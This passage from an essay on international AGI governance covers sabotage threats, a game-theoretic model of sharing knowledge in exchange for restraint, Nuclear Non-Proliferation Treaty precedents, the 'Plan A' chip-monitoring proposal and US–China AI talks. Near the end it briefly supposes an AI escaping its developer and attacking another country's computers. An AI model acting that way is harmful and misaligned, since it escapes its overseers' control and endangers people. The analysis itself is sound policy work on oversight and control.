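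That answer is reasonable if the alternative is an unrestrained race, because even an unreliable threat might make a government hesitate before spending a trillion dollars on a project its rivals could wreck. The answer is less convincing as an argument against a treaty. The inspections in MIRI's draft would give states much of the information they need to threaten sabotage, and Article XII keeps the threat while adding rules about when to carry it out.

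A country might sabotage a rival's AGI project because it fears an accident or because it fears the rival's dominance. A verified safe design would remove only the first reason. If China built an AGI with a proof that it would obey Chinese officials, the United States would have less reason to fear an accident but more reason to fear Chinese dominance. If the proof made the project more likely to succeed, the United States might even sabotage it sooner. To reassure rivals, the specification would have to protect them too, and they would need to check that the running system followed it.

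### Sharing knowledge in return for restraint

States could also reward each other for holding back. Stafford and Trager model two states researching AI, one ahead of the other. Each discovery brings immediate benefits, but new technology can cause accidents that harm both states. Eventually one discovery produces a "transformative" AI, which gives the state that made it a large advantage and leaves the other worse off.

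The states can make a deal. Whenever the leader makes a discovery, it gives the follower an older one, so the gap between them stays the same. In return, the follower does no research. If either state breaks the deal, both race from then on. The follower gets technology without paying for research, the leader is sure to finish first, and both have fewer accidents because the follower uses only what the leader has already tested.

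Sharing knowledge can persuade a follower to stop racing when money can't. If the leader only pays the follower to stop, the gap between them grows until the follower is too far behind to be a threat, and the leader can then stop paying. A follower that expects this will refuse the money and race while it still has a chance. Shared knowledge keeps the follower close enough to punish the leader for breaking the agreement.

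Whether the two states can agree depends on how far apart they are. One might expect a follower with no hope of winning to give up, but it may still want the smaller benefits of research. Let α be the total benefit from one discovery in each period, which the states split once both have it. Let ν be the chance of making a discovery in a period, and δ the value of a benefit next period compared with the same benefit now. Research costs 1, and φλ is the expected harm to the follower from its own accidents. A follower that can't win will still do research if

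ν × (α/2) × δ/(1 − δ) > 1 + φλ.

In one of Stafford and Trager's examples, α is 0.9, ν is 0.4, δ is 0.95 and φλ is 0.25. The left side is about 3.4 and the right side is 1.25, so the follower never gives up on its own. The states avoid a race at only one distance.

| Discoveries the follower is behind | Follower | Leader | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Prefers to race | Willing to share | Race |
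| 2 | Willing to stop | Willing to share | Deal |
| 3 or more | Willing to stop | Prefers to race | Race |

A follower one step behind has too good a chance of winning to stop. A leader three steps ahead has too little to fear to bother sharing. Surprisingly, a deal can become *harder* to reach when less is at stake. If losing costs a quarter as much as it does in this example, the leader prefers to race at every distance. (If the ordinary benefits of research are low enough, though, a large gap does prevent a race.)

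Stafford and Trager also find that a deal can survive without verification. In one version, the follower can do research in secret but may prefer not to if transformative AI is a long way off or accidents are likely and harmful, because cheating means paying for research it could get free. In another version, the follower can't see what the leader has discovered, so the leader hands over one discovery on a fixed schedule. A missed delivery ends the deal, even if the leader was unlucky and had nothing new to share.

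These results hold only for some parameter values, and each version hides only one state's actions. Two states that both hid their actions would be in a more difficult position.

### Offering a safe design on conditions

The owner of a verified safe design could try a similar deal by sharing it only with developers who accept conditions, such as admitting inspectors or keeping their systems below some level of capability.

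This would be harder than sharing a series of discoveries, because a developer that has the whole design no longer needs the owner. The owner could hold something back by releasing the design in parts, or by supplying a new proof for each improvement. It could also let others use the finished system without showing them how it works. Stafford and Trager mention this last option as another way to compensate a follower.

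A bigger problem is that the owner would hurt itself by carrying out its threat. If it withheld the design from a developer that broke the conditions, that developer might build an unsafe AGI without it, causing a disaster that could kill the owner too. A reckless developer could even threaten to build an AGI without the design unless the owner handed it over on the developer's terms.

The owner of the safety knowledge would probably do better to give it to everyone and attach the conditions to something else that developers want, such as chips or more capable systems. It could then punish a violator without making the violator's AI more dangerous. But this works only if the owner has such things to offer, and a small research group that had only a proof would have very little to bargain with.

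### The nuclear record

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty is the main historical example of this kind of deal. Countries without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them in return for help with civilian nuclear technology. Stafford and Trager write that the first draft, which the United States and the Soviet Union negotiated, dealt only with weapons. Other countries, several of which could have built a bomb within a decade, objected that it discriminated against them. The superpowers then agreed to add guarantees about peaceful technology.

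By one count, about 40 countries can build nuclear weapons, but only nine have built them. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty probably deserves some of the credit, though alliances also helped, since many countries rely on American protection. The evidence on civilian nuclear assistance is mixed. Some studies have found that countries that received it were more likely to pursue weapons, though one of them also found that countries that joined the treaty were less likely to start a weapons programme.

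North Korea joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, withdrew, and tested a nuclear weapon in 2006. The United Nations imposed sanctions, but North Korea kept its programme. India, Pakistan and Israel never signed the treaty and also built nuclear weapons.

MIRI's draft has a much stricter rule for withdrawal because of cases like North Korea. A country would have to give a year's notice and surrender or disable its large chip clusters and its equipment for making advanced chips. If it later tried to build a superintelligence, the remaining parties could still attack it. The rule is sensible in principle, but a country that had decided to leave might keep its chips, and it would be especially hard to force the United States or China to give theirs up.

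The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty has only had to keep the number of nuclear powers low, and the world has so far survived with nine. An AGI treaty that stopped 31 of 40 capable countries would also leave nine, and it would be a failure if one unsafe AGI can destroy humanity. It would be a considerable success under the conditions where Yudkowsky thought a majority of safe AIs could protect everyone.

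### Plan A

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by Daniel Kokotajlo, published a proposal that combines a treaty with continued development. *AI 2040* depicts a world that follows this "Plan A", in which American and Chinese cooperation delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Thomas Larsen of the project told Axios (*First look*, 2026) that development should take "maybe a decade or so, as opposed to just a single year".

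*Introducing Plan A*, an Astral Codex Ten blog post by a contributor to the plan, explains how the two countries would do this without trusting each other. They would jointly control the supply of new chips, find existing ones through sales records, and move nearly all of them to data centres that both could audit. The monitoring technology would supposedly take a year or two to prepare.

From the early 2030s, the two countries would raise a common limit on AI capabilities. They would stop raising it in the mid-2030s, when AI systems were about as capable as the best human experts. For years, huge numbers of these systems would work on alignment under heavy guard. In the best case, they would replace today's AI with a more mathematical kind that people could prove was aligned.

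A verified safe design would therefore arrive near the end of Plan A, when most of the machinery for enforcing it was already in place. The data centres would be under joint inspection, so a developer who rejected the design would have almost nowhere to run a rival system. This is a much better position than the one in *Imposing FAI*, where the design comes first and the machinery for enforcing it has to be built afterwards.

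The plan estimates that the two countries could trace 98.5% of existing chips, but the other 1.5% could still be a lot of computing power. If one country had a tenth of Epoch AI's world total for the end of 2025 and hid 1.5% of its share, it would be hiding the equivalent of 24,000 H100s. These could perform about 2 × 10^26 operations in 100 days at full speed, or 200 times the upper limit in MIRI's draft.

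The AI Futures Project calculates that a hidden project of this kind would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. The plan has to finish within a decade or two partly for this reason, and partly because treaties collapse and better algorithms make small clusters more dangerous. However, *Additional research for Plan A* says the group's researchers had different intuitions about secret projects and remain substantially uncertain.

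The AI Futures Project concludes that cheating on the agreement wouldn't be worthwhile, based on an estimate that a secret project would have less than a 10% chance of victory. A commenter on its blog disagrees, arguing that China might value the agreement simply for slowing America down, so a secret project would be a bonus even if it failed. The criticism is fair, although China would also have to consider how America would respond if it caught China cheating.

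Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, doubts that the countries could set up the inspections in time. He points out that the plan allows about three years to go from immature prototypes to worldwide enforcement, even though, by its own assessment, many essential systems don't exist yet. He also argues that the two sides would still have to trust, among other things, the first declarations of who owns which chips, the monitoring equipment and the people who settle disputes. Calling the agreement "trustless" is therefore an exaggeration, but the inspections could still make large violations much harder to hide.

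### Washington and Beijing

MIRI's draft and Plan A both depend on an agreement between the United States and China. Reuters reported in September 2026 that the two countries had agreed on a dialogue about AI after President Trump met President Xi Jinping. On 25 September, the United States announced it as a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", along with a channel for communicating about AI incidents. China's statement the next day called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The next exchange was due by November.

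An incident channel is a modest but useful start. If an AI escaped from a company in one country and attacked computers in the other, a quick explanation might keep the second country from treating the attack as deliberate. Scher and colleagues recommend starting with confidence-building measures like this and adding restrictions later. But neither announcement committed anyone to limit training, declare chips or admit inspectors.

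Relations between the United States and China have been difficult since then. America's tighter chip restrictions also make it harder to propose joint control of the chip supply, because China would have to agree to share control with a country that is trying to keep the best chips from it.

Some people would rather see an alliance of democracies win the race to build AGI while holding China back. Max Tegmark argued against this in 2024. He thinks people are closer to building AGI than to controlling it, so the alliance would be racing towards a machine that neither side could control, and both would lose whichever got there first.

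A verified safe design would resolve much of Tegmark's objection, because the alliance would know how to control what it built. But China would still have strong reasons to sabotage the project, and the alliance would have to either share the design or accept that its rivals might build an AGI that doesn't use it.
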